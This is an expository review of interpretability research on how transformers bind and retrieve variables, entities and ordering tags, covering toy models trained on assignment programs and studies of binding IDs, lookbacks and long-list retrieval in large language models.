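Wu and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on a task that requires binding and little else. Each input is a program of 17 lines. The first 16 assign a digit or another variable to a variable, and the last names the variable whose value the model must give. A short example is:

> b = 8, q = b, d = 3, z = q, #z:

The answer is 8, because z refers to q, q to b, and b to 8. Wu and colleagues call this a three-hop program, and their programs had one to four hops, in equal proportions. The line "d = 3" is a distractor. Many programs contained chains of distractors, some of which branched off the chain that led to the answer.

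These distractors were necessary because, in early experiments with simpler programs, models learned shortcuts, such as giving the digit at the end of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made a chain's probability of growing proportional to the cube of its length, so that a program usually contained several long chains. The model had to find out which of them led to the variable in the last line.

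The researchers generated 500,000 programs and used 450,000 for training. The model had 37.8 million parameters, in 12 layers with 8 heads each, and its residual stream had 512 entries per token. Every letter, digit and symbol was a separate token. Before training, the model had seen no ordinary language or computer code, so it couldn't have started with a binding mechanism. By the end of training, it answered more than 99.9% of the 49,000 test programs correctly.

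Its accuracy improved in two sudden jumps, which divide the training into three phases.

| Phase | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Up to step 800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, but has no way of choosing the right one |
| From step 1,200 | Jumps to 56% | Mostly gives the digit from line 1 or line 2 |
| Up to step 105,400 | Rises from 56% to over 99.9% | Follows the chain of assignments |

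The third phase starts at step 14,000 in Wu and colleagues' charts but at step 34,000 in their text. Five more training runs from other random starting points went through the same three phases.

The shortcut in the second phase worked because the digit at the root of a long chain tends to come early in the program. The model was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. This breakdown suggests that the model's 56% accuracy on such programs came mostly from learning where answers tend to be, rather than from learning binding imperfectly.

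### Following a digit through the network

To find out how the final model worked, Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions. For each program, they made a second version with a different digit at the root of the chain, such as "b = 3" instead of "b = 8". They took internal states from the model's run on the second version and inserted them into its run on the original, one position and layer at a time. If the model then answered 3, the inserted state carried the value.

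When the answer was not on one of the first lines, the positions that mattered were the right-hand sides of the assignments in the chain. In the example, the value starts at "8", moves to "b" in "q = b", then to "q" in "z = q", and finally to the last line. The model passes the value forwards from the root, whereas a person would probably start from z and work backwards.

They then did the same with the output of individual heads, using only programs whose answer came after line 2.

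| Step | Heads that carry the value |
|---|---|
| First hop | Head 5 in layer 6 and, to a lesser extent, head 7 in layer 7 |
| Second and third hops | Mainly head 2 in layer 7, head 3 in layer 8 and head 4 in layer 9 |
| To the position where the model answers | Heads 2, 3 and 7 in layer 11 |

Head 3 in layer 8 takes part in both the second and the third hop. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that the model represents variables similarly at each hop, so one head can serve both. A mechanism with a separate head for every step would be closer to a set of memorised cases.

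These interventions show which heads carry the digit, but not what makes those heads attend to the right line. The two versions of a program differ only in their digits, so any match between variable names stays the same. The evidence is also weaker for four-hop programs, which have the longest chains, because the interventions traced the value only as far as the second assignment.

### Where the model keeps names and values

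For "q = b" to pass on the value of q, the position of "b" has to hold both the name "q" and the value 8. Wu and colleagues looked for them in separate parts of the vector at that position. They used principal component analysis to reduce the vector's 512 entries to 256 components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. They trained one linear classifier to identify the digit and another the variable's name, with a penalty that made each use few components. The digit classifier needed 10 and the name classifier 26.

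A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so they tested the two sets by swapping each between programs while leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. Swapping the 10 digit components had the intended effect on the answer in 92.17% of cases, and swapping the 26 name components did so in 87.08%. This is the best evidence in the study that the model stores bindings. A name and a value share one position but occupy different directions, and later layers use both. The name swaps also help to answer what the head experiments left open, because they change what a later head can match.

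Wu and colleagues therefore describe the residual stream as addressable memory. They also tested whether the model keeps a record of every variable's value at the end of each line, as a computer running the program would. The best linear classifier read out only 30.87% of the assigned values from any one layer, and the complete record in 8.90% of cases. They suggest that the model tracks only the bindings it needs for the answer.

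The causal mask limits how far that suggestion can apply. The assignments come before the last line, so the vectors at their positions can't depend on which variable the last line names. The model computes the same thing at "q = b" whether q belongs to the relevant chain or to a distractor. It can be selective only once it reaches the last line. The low scores are also compatible with a complete record in which each assignment's value is stored on its own line.

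### The shortcut that survived

The trained model still used the digit on line 1. When the answer was on that line in a program with two or more hops, the first layers moved the digit to the final colon without passing it along the chain. Throughout training, inserting a different digit there changed the answer in over 80% of cases. For one-hop programs with the answer on line 1, the model seemed to use both routes.

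Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism developed on top of the earlier shortcuts and overrides them only when necessary. They contrast this with the common account of sudden improvements in training, in which a general solution replaces superficial ones. Their results support the conclusion only for line 1. The shortcut for line 2 affected the answer early in training, but after that the general mechanism determined it.

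The surviving shortcut causes errors that don't show up in the overall accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained the model only on programs of the standard length, then tested it on programs with 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy remained high when the answer was on line 2 or later. When it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. The general mechanism could presumably have followed these chains, but it did not correct the shortcut. Two programs with the same chain of assignments could therefore get different answers only because the chain starts on a different line.

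### How the model does on the four conditions

The model meets the first condition for the symbols it knows. Wu and colleagues trained another copy without 10% of the 260 possible letter-digit pairs, and it did about as well on programs that used those pairs. This rules out a memorised table of pairs, but it doesn't show that the model could bind a symbol it had never seen in any assignment.

On the second condition, every program assigns new values, and the model follows them without retraining. But in the programs that Wu and colleagues show, no variable is assigned a value twice, so the high accuracy gives little evidence of whether a later assignment would replace an earlier one.

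The third condition holds only in part. The head used for two hops and the shared directions for names and digits are what we would expect if a single operation handled all values. But the model finds answers on line 1 by a different method, which depends on their position and not on any variable's name.

As for the fourth, the model keeps 16 assignments apart almost perfectly, even when distractor chains share variables with the right one. It also handles 25 lines if the answer isn't on line 1. But these programs are too short to show whether its attention would blur over long lists. In the calculation above, a score of 5 would give the match 0.86 of the weight among 25 items.

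The mechanism as described is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy on chains of up to 13 hops, which held as long as the answer was not on line 1 or 2. A value that moves one link per layer can't cross 13 links in 12 layers, so the model must combine or skip some steps, or use another shortcut. If these programs had the usual 16 assignments, a chain of 13 would leave only three lines for distractors, and the model would have few digits to choose between. Wu and colleagues take the accuracy as a sign of a systematic solution, but they did not trace how the model solves such long chains.

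### A smaller model that adds the values it fetches

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studied a transformer small enough that a binding can be traced from the moment it is made. The model had two layers with one head each, and only the second layer had an MLP. Its task was to add two numbers, either of which could be given as a variable, as in "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", where the answer is 36. There were 12 variables, and sums wrapped around at 59, so 58 + 3 gave 2.

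The trained model divides the work between its two layers.

1. In the first layer, each number in an assignment attends to the variable just before it and copies that variable's name. The position of "17" then holds both "17" and "b", which makes the binding and stores it.
2. Also in the first layer, the final "=" attends to the two terms of the sum and picks up the name "b" from one of them.
3. In the second layer, the "=" attends to the number whose stored name matches the one it has picked up. This dereferences "b" and brings 17 to the last position. A term that is already a number needs no lookup, so the "=" attends to it directly.
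4. The MLP adds the two numbers.

The first three steps are a modified induction head, with the first layer doing the job of the previous-token head. Exoo and colleagues confirmed this by calculating the second layer's scores for all pairs of stored variable names, which were highest when the two names were the same. For the last step, they added the output-value vectors for two numbers and passed the result through the MLP and the unembedding without running the rest of the model. This gave the right answer for 99.94% of all number pairs. The same adding mechanism therefore works whether the model finds a number in the sum or has to look it up.

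The training data left out about 30% of all pairs of numbers in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, "c + 3" with c = 1 was missing too. Some variables also never appeared as the first term of a sum, and others never as the second. The final model got 99.4% of the missing sums right, and 99.6% of those with variables in new places. It learned to add plain numbers before it learned to look up variables, which it did in a sudden improvement around step 5,300.

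Even then, the model failed on one variable, b, for roughly another 9,000 steps when a sum had b in a position where it had never appeared during training. The "=" attended too little to b in the first layer, so the second layer had no name to match and did not find b's number. The same problem affected k in another training run. A researcher who tested only the other variables during this period could have concluded that the mechanism worked for every variable.

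Exoo and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why the lookup develops. They use a simplified model and assume that its first layer already copies and its MLP already adds. Training on sums with one variable then pushes the second layer's query-key matrix towards matching each variable's name with itself. This explains how the lookup could develop once the other parts of the mechanism exist, but not how all the parts arise together.

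Their evidence comes from the model's parameters, attention patterns, probes and the isolated calculation, whereas Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions. In a model with one head per layer, this evidence leaves few other routes the computation could take, and the account covers all three parts of binding. But the second layer brings both numbers to the same position as a sum, and since 17 + 19 equals 19 + 17, the model never has to remember which number came from which term. A task with subtraction would have required that further binding.

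## How language models tag and retrieve paired items

The small transformers that learned to follow assignments were trained only on assignments and sums. They stored each variable's name and value together in the residual stream at one position. A model trained on ordinary text might do the same with the names and cities in "Ann lives in Rome. Bob lives in Oslo." Or it might link Ann and Rome only through its attention weights, with some head attending from one to the other.

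Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by copying vectors from one text into another. If they copy the vector at "Rome" and the model's answers change to match the link, then the vector carried the link. Such experiments on several families of language models suggest that the vectors do carry it, usually as a tag more abstract than a name, which marks which pair an item belongs to or where it came in the order.

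### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models statements such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", then asked which city Bob lives in. A model can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the text links Bob to Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same binding ID, and answers a question about Bob by retrieving the country whose ID matches his.

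They represent the ID as a vector that the model adds to the content. For person $e$ and country $a$ in pair number $k$, the vectors are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ is the content and $b$ is the tag. The person's tag and the country's tag can be different vectors, so whatever looks up the answer has to match the two kinds with each other.

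In the first test, Feng and Steinhardt ran the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on two texts with different people and countries. They copied the vectors at one country, from every layer, into the run on the other text and kept the rest of that text's vectors fixed. Suppose the second text starts with Carol and Peru. When Peru's vectors replace France's, the model treats Peru as Alice's country and still answers correctly about Bob. Peru belonged to Carol in the original text, so if its vectors had carried her name, nothing would have linked them to Alice. They apparently carried a tag for "first pair", which matched Alice's.

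The lookup doesn't depend on the tokens' positions in the text, so the tag isn't simply a position, although the model may have used word order to assign the tags. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by gradually changing the positions encoded in the two people's vectors until they had swapped, and the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries shifted the scores a little, but a later position raised a country's score regardless of which person it belonged to.

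To test the additive form, they needed to change a tag without changing the content. They averaged the vectors at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first. The content largely averages out, leaving the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags. The table gives the accuracy against the original text, where guessing between the two countries would score 0.5.

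| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Countries only, random vector of the same length | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| People only, random vector of the same length | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A score near zero means the model reliably gave the other person's country. If the edits had merely damaged the vectors, accuracy would have fallen towards 0.5, and making both edits at once would not have restored it.

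The model can also use tags that it did not produce itself. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA with weighted sums of other tags, and the model still distinguished the pairs if the new tags were far enough from each other. When the new tags were close together, the model confused the pairs and accuracy fell to about 50%.

Tags from one task often worked in another. With three pairs in the text, tags estimated from the same task gave an accuracy of 0.88, where chance is 0.33. Tags from a version that listed all the people before all the countries gave 0.87, and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71. Tags from short biographies gave only 0.47. The interventions worked better in larger models in both the LLaMA and Pythia families. However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task where the model used a different mechanism, which they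 call direct binding. They suggested that attention heads might compare the tags, but did not test this.

### Ordering IDs

In these texts the first person always belonged with the first country, so a tag that seems to mark the first pair could equally mark the first position in the order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked directly for a representation of order. Their texts list seven objects in seven boxes, starting with "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and end with an incomplete sentence such as "Box Z contains the".

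Dai and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the vectors at the box label in that last sentence. In the middle layers of Llama-2 7B, the first component followed the order in which the boxes had appeared, regardless of their letters. They call this information the ordering ID.

They then added equal steps along this direction to the layer 8 vector at "Z", the label of the box that came first in the list and held the coffee.

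| Steps added | Object at that place in the list | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | coffee | coffee |
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

If each place in the order occupies a range along the direction, a step of fixed size can stay within one range or skip the next, which could explain the miss at step 3. Across the whole dataset and five others with different verbs, an object's score was generally highest when the number of steps matched its place in the list.

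To check that the direction did not just encode token position, Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, which changed the items' positions but not their order. Values along the direction correlated strongly with the order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

As another control, Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts to mention the same boxes and objects in the same order without saying which object was in which box. Values along the direction still rose together for boxes and objects almost as closely as before. The ordering ID therefore mainly records an item's place in the order, and much less which items belong together. A model can still use it for binding by matching the third box with the third object, but this only works when the two orders agree. In lists where one box held several objects, the values for a box and its own objects were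 still closer than those for arbitrary pairs, so the tags may partly adapt to such lists.

Dai and colleagues analysed only the vectors in the last sentence. Their results therefore show that the tag affects which object the model retrieves, but not how the model writes tags while reading the list or which heads use them.

### Four groups of heads

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) looked for those heads in Llama-7B, also using boxes and their contents. The researchers used path patching to work backwards from the answer, as Wang and colleagues did for the indirect-object task, and found 72 heads in four groups.

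| Group | Where it acts | What it mainly encodes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Final token | The right object |
| B | Final token | Positional information |
| C | Box label in the question | Positional information |
| D | Earlier mention of that label | None of the three kinds of information tested |

Some groups affect the next group's queries, and others affect its values. Groups B and C carry information about where to attend, and group A carries the object. This division fits the evidence from the tags, because the model seems to identify the relevant item before it retrieves the word.

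The same circuit was also mainly responsible for tracking objects in three fine-tuned versions of the model. One of these, fine-tuned on arithmetic, tracked objects much better than the original. The groups kept the same roles, so fine-tuning seems to have improved the existing mechanism without replacing it.

### Addresses, pointers and payloads

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives a single account of tagging and retrieval. The study mainly used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and stories in which two people each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains, or answer "unknown" if she couldn't know.

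They call the repeated pattern in their results a lookback. It works as follows:

1. An early token acquires a source reference, such as an ordering ID that marks Carla as the second character.
2. Attention copies this reference to a later token that holds something worth retrieving, here "coffee". The copy is the address, and the information stored beside it in the same vector is the payload.
3. When the question arrives, attention copies the same reference to the final token. This second copy is the pointer.
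4. A head at the final token turns the pointer into a query, which matches the key that it computes from the address. The head attends to "coffee", and its output-value circuit brings the payload forward.

If $p_i$ is the part of the final token's vector that holds the pointer, and $d_j$ the part of the vector at "coffee" that holds the address, then the head's score contains the term

$$\frac{p_i\,W_Q W_K^{\top} d_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

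The pointer and the address only have to give a large product after the head's matrices transform them, so they don't have to be identical. A lookback copies the reference twice, once as the pointer and once as the address. In an induction head, the model copies the word "Aunt" only to the following token, and the second "Aunt" in the text provides the query.

The model needs two lookbacks for Carla's cup. In the binding lookback, the pointer holds the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup, and the payload is the ordering ID of the drink, "second". The answer lookback then uses that ID as its pointer, and its payload is the word "coffee".

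### From coffee to beer

Prakash and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions on the final token. In the original story, the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. They wrote another story in which Carla and her cup come first and both drinks are new, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. They kept the question the same. They took the final token's vector from the run on the tea story and inserted it into the run on the coffee story, one layer at a time.

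| If the inserted vector holds | The model should answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | coffee |
| The names "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |
| The answer from its own story | tea |
| The order of the right drink, "first" | beer |

Inserting the vector between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. Neither run would have produced this word on its own, and "beer" does not appear in the tea story, so the vector can't have contained the word. It must have contained information that selected a drink from whichever story the model was processing. After layer 56, the same intervention produced "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the model had retrieved the word and the vector contained it.

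The attention weight on "coffee" could be large whether the model uses a pointer or a copied answer, and an intervention showing only that the final token matters would also fit both. The change to "beer" distinguishes them because the two would lead to different words.

The two stories share a template, so this experiment alone can't distinguish "first drink" from a fixed token position. But Prakash and colleagues found the same effect between layers 33 and 51 in pairs of entirely different stories from BigToM, an existing benchmark, where a fixed position is an unlikely explanation. However, the pointer occupied different directions in the vector in the two sets of stories, so the model may use the same mechanism for both but encode the pointer differently.

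### Where the tags are stored

The intervention on the final token concerns retrieval. To find what information the drink tokens carry, Prakash and colleagues reversed the order of the story's two sentences. The words are the same, and Bob still fills the bottle with beer, but the beer now comes second. They then replaced the vector at "beer" in the original run with the vector at "beer" from the reversed version, and did the same for "coffee".

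If the vector at "beer" had stored the names "Bob" and "bottle", swapping it would have changed nothing, because both versions of the story pair them with beer. But the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably for swaps between layers 33 and 38. The ordering IDs explain why. Carla is the second character in the original story, so the question creates a pointer to "second". After the swap, that pointer leads to the vector at "beer", which is now the one tagged "second".

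They also changed the ordering IDs at the characters and containers, where the IDs originate. This had little effect when the model could recompute everything afterwards, because the address and the pointer changed together and still matched. When they held the vectors at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model gave the other drink. A single tag that stays at the names and is never copied would not explain why the result depends on holding the drinks fixed.

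Together, the interventions give the following sequence for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

| Layers | Token | What its vector holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers in the story | Their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | Drinks in the story | Ordering IDs of the character and container, and of the drink |
| 34–52 | Final token | Ordering ID of the right drink |
| After 56 | Final token | The drink itself |

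A third lookback deals with sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". Changing the model's state at that sentence had an effect only up to layer 23, and changing it at the question and answer had an effect only after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to change both places at once to have an effect, as expected if an address in one place has to match a pointer in the other. Prakash and colleagues are less certain what this lookback retrieves, but they suspect it is the ordering ID of the character being watched.

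The researchers found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. With three characters, containers and drinks, they confirmed it only in the Qwen model, and only when the characters could not see each other. No model reliably solved the harder version. The interventions used only examples that the model answered correctly, so they show how it succeeds on short, regular stories. On longer lists, order may not be the only cue it uses.

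### One selector for reality, belief and fiction

An object can have different values in different contexts, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." To answer a question about the cup, the model must select the right context as well as the right object. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, argue that models use one small subspace to select the context, whether it is a painting, a belief, a hypothetical situation or the past. The paper is a July 2026 preprint, and part of its account relies on a companion preprint by the same authors.

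A subspace was trained so that copying its contents from another text would make the model give the colour from that text. In Qwen2.5-3B, a four-dimensional learned subspace succeeded every time. A single random direction succeeded in 58% of cases because the inserted vector also carried information about the colour, so only the margin above that baseline counts as evidence. A direction calculated by subtracting average vectors did no better than the random one.

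To test whether the selector is shared, they trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind of context and used it unchanged on the others. The transfer index compares its success rate with that of a random subspace of the same size:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{rate on other types} - \text{random rate}}{\text{rate on its own type} - \text{random rate}}$$

For example, if a subspace has a success rate of 0.83 on other types and 1.00 on its own type, and a random subspace has a rate of 0.38, the index is $(0.83 - 0.38) / (1.00 - 0.38) \approx 0.73$. The threshold for a shared mechanism was set in advance at an index of at least 0.7. In all three models, the subspaces succeeded every time on their own type.

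| Model | Transfer index | Lowest of three runs | Highest of three runs | Rate on other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.889 | 0.92 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.79–0.84 |

Random subspaces succeeded in only 28 to 38% of cases, so the transfer is substantial. However, only Pythia exceeded the threshold in every run, and subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others.

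In a control similar to the change from coffee to beer, Steele and colleagues inserted a vector from a text whose painting had a different colour. The model mostly gave the colour of the painting in the text it was given, which suggests that the subspace selects a context and doesn't carry a colour. They describe this control for paintings, but it would be useful for every pair of types in the transfer test, because a learned subspace that carried colours could also transfer between types and beat a random subspace.

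The transfer test might also succeed because each text contrasts reality with only one alternative, so a subspace that marked only "not reality" could work for both beliefs and paintings. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the selectors for two alternative contexts can be separated. In larger models, they found that "used to believe" and "believes" have separate selectors, with no transfer between them, though they share the subspace that stores the value. The "one mechanism" is therefore better described as a common format than as a single selector.

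Other results from Steele and colleagues are consistent with the model looking up a value when it needs it. When a text gave colours for two objects, the vector at a later mention of one object identified that object's colours only slightly better than the other's, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. Yet models can still answer questions about such texts. Steele and colleagues infer that the model rereads the value from its source instead of keeping it at the later mention.

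### What attention still does

In these accounts, tags in the residual stream store the binding, and attention uses them to look up the paired item. Editing a tag changes the answer even though the text stays the same, so the tags help determine what attention retrieves. In the story about Carla, the model fetches the word "coffee" only between layers 52 and 56, long after it has put the tags in place. By then it is matching "second drink" rather than Carla or her cup, so a heatmap line from the question to "coffee" would not show whose drink it was.

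Someone who interprets attention as binding can still claim that binding depends on attention, because the model needs it both to bring Carla's ordering ID to "coffee" and to retrieve the drink. Lookbacks also fit Dhayalkar's vocabulary well, with the address as a role, the pointer as a cue and the payload as a filler. They also explain how a key and a value computed from the same vector can carry different information, a step his description left out. The key carries the address and the value carries the payload.

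A defender can also treat a head's attention weights as a record of what the model retrieved, if interventions have shown what that head matches and copies. Suppose the correct answer for Carla is "coffee" but the model answers "beer". A large weight on "beer" would suggest that the model followed the wrong pointer or found the wrong address, whereas a large weight on "coffee" would suggest that something went wrong after the lookup.

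Evidence about individual heads in Llama-3-70B is still limited. Prakash and colleagues compared the heads' matrices with the subspaces that hold the pointer and the payload, and found the closest matches in later layers. The heads that match best are candidates for doing the dereferencing, but the researchers did not ablate them one by one to see whether the model depends on them.

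## Long lists and changing states as tests of the discrete-variable reading

A variable in a computer program works as well among twenty others as among two, and the program can change its value. Much of the evidence for ordering IDs and lookbacks comes from texts with only two or three pairs that never change. Long lists and boxes with changing contents are better tests of whether language models have anything like a program's variables.

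### Three signals that can select an answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave language models lists of up to 20 groups of linked items, such as people and the food each one loves. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the tasks, and two of the models did all ten. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the vector at the final token can select an answer in three ways:

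- The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list, such as "second".
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, such as "Ann", and finds the item that belongs with it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that came from the answer's own token and leads back to it.

On an ordinary text all three select the same word. To separate them, the researchers paired texts like these:

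| Place in the list | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| The question is about | Tim | Ann |

They took the final token's vector from the run on the second text, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer, and inserted it into the run on the first. The question in the second text is about Ann, who comes second and loves pie. If the inserted vector carries the position "second", the model should answer "jam". If it carries the name "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it carries a pointer to "pie", "pie". If it carries none of these, the answer should stay "tea".

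### Why the causal mask calls for a pointer

The lexical mechanism can't answer "Who loves pie?" about the first text. It would need the vector at "Pete" to contain "pie", but the causal mask prevents this because "Pete" comes before "pie". The model could still find Pete by position, but only if it can tell the third group from its neighbours.

The reflexive mechanism gets around the mask in three steps. While the model reads the list, the position of "pie" picks up a pointer to "Pete". When the question mentions "pie", that token attends back to the earlier "pie" and copies the pointer. The final token then uses the pointer to find "Pete".

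Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the second step by blocking attention. When the answer came first in its group, accuracy fell to 6% if they stopped the question's word from attending to its earlier mention and the token just after that mention in layers 8 to 12. When the answer came later in the group, accuracy was still 90% even if they stopped the question's word from attending to any item in the list at any layer. The lexical mechanism doesn't depend on this attention, because the question already contains the word it uses.

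With the paired texts alone, a vector that produces "pie" might contain the word itself instead of a pointer to it. The researchers therefore changed the second text's answer to a word absent from the first text, such as "cod". The inserted vector no longer produced the second text's answer, as expected of a pointer with nothing to point to. When they inserted the vector from one layer later, the model did produce the absent word, so it does not generally avoid words missing from the text.

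### Position in the middle of a list

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer at both ends of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers there were words that none of the three mechanisms selected, and they clustered around the position that the positional signal indicated. If the signal pointed to the ninth group, for example, the model's answer might come from the eighth or the tenth.

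The lexical and reflexive signals were sharper and took over in the middle. The lexical mechanism did most of this work when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive one when it came first. To see whether the three could account for the model's choices together, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula for the score of the candidate in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}(i_L)\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}(i_R)\,[i = i_R]$$

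Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals select. Each square bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each favour exactly one group. The positional signal is a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ whose width $\sigma$ depends on position in the list.

The researchers compared the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities for the 20 candidates. The similarity score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The table gives results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on a task about musicians, with three items in each group.

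| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but position selects one exact group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| One exact position and nothing else | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
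| Every candidate equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The average of 0.95 is the "95% agreement" that Gur-Arieh and colleagues report. It compares the formula with the model's probabilities averaged over 150 interventions for each combination of places, so it shows how well the formula describes typical behaviour, not what share of answers it predicts. Giving every candidate the same probability scores about 0.5. The comparisons within the table are more informative. Using only an exact position scores worse than this equal-probability baseline, and allowing the position to spread adds about 0.1 to the full formula's score.

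Longer lists also contain more tokens, but the number of groups contributes more to the blurring. Padding shorter lists with filler to the length of the 20-group list hardly changed the results. However, about 10,000 tokens of filler weakened the lexical signal and nearly eliminated the positional signal for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

### How closely the addresses lie

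*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for the blurring. Zhou recorded the final token's vector for a question about the first fact in a list and for a question about the second, and averaged the difference over many lists. Adding this average when the model is asked about the first fact of a new list should make it answer from the second. Across all possible changes of position in lists of four facts, such vectors produced the intended answer in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B, while random directions almost never did.

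The address represents the position of the fact rather than the position of the name. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. For at least 96% of such questions in each model, the vector was closer to the typical vector for the second fact than to the one for the third.

In lists of up to eight facts, the distance between neighbouring addresses shrank towards the end. The closer an address was to its nearest neighbour, the less reliably Zhou could steer the model to it, and this spacing explained 82% of the variation within models. Suppose that a lookup goes to the nearest address, that two addresses are a distance $d$ apart, and that noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts the vector. The noise carries the lookup past the midpoint with probability

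$$P(\text{wrong neighbour}) = \bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the upper tail of the normal distribution. If the addresses are $4\sigma$ apart, the probability is about 2%. At $2\sigma$ it is 16%.

Zhou concludes that models find a fact by its order in the list rather than by the name in the question, which seems to contradict the lexical mechanism. But averaging the vectors over lists with different names cancels most of what is specific to a name, so the averaged vectors could hardly have carried a lexical signal. Zhou also accepts that models use the lexical and reflexive mechanisms on long lists.

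### Boxes whose contents change

Unlike a list, the texts in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) require the model to give up links it has made. Each text first describes the contents of seven boxes, then gives a series of operations that add a new object, remove one or move one to another box. If Box 1 starts with a peach, and the operations add a watch and move an apple there from Box 0, the model should complete "Box 1 contains the" with all three objects.

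A program would probably update its record of the boxes after each operation. Tang and colleagues looked for such a record by training linear probes on the vector at the final "the". The table gives the accuracy in CodeLlama-13B for objects that the text mentions.

| What the probe has to identify | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which box, if any, holds each object | Below 0.3 | About 0.12 |
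| Whether each object is in the queried box | Near 0.9 | About 0.5 |

The accuracy of 0.9 overstates what the second kind of probe can do. Most objects are not in the queried box, so a probe can score well by usually predicting that an object is absent. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of their positive predictions were correct. Probes did much worse earlier in the text, at the box numbers within the operations. Their accuracy there was almost as high, at 88%, but they found only 29% of the objects, and only 13% of their positive predictions were correct.

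Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information once the question makes clear which box matters, rather than keeping a running record of the boxes. As with Wu and colleagues' model, a probe on one vector could miss a record spread over many tokens. The poor results at the operations make such a record less likely, but only if a linear probe could read its contents.

The model appears to combine the operations in parallel rather than apply them one after another in successive layers at the final token. If it applied them in sequence, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers. They were not, even in texts that the model completed correctly.

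The model processes a sentence that puts an object into a box much as it processes the initial description of the boxes' contents. Tang and colleagues found the same four groups of heads that Prakash and colleagues had identified for boxes whose contents don't change. The heads that link an object to its box were mostly different for the two kinds of sentence, but both sets of heads used the same directions in the final token's vector to pass on the object's position.

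### A removal tag without a box number

Removal works differently. When Tang and colleagues added a sentence that removed an object, the object became less likely relative to the others in the text. The effect was weaker but still present when the sentence was about a different box from the one in the question.

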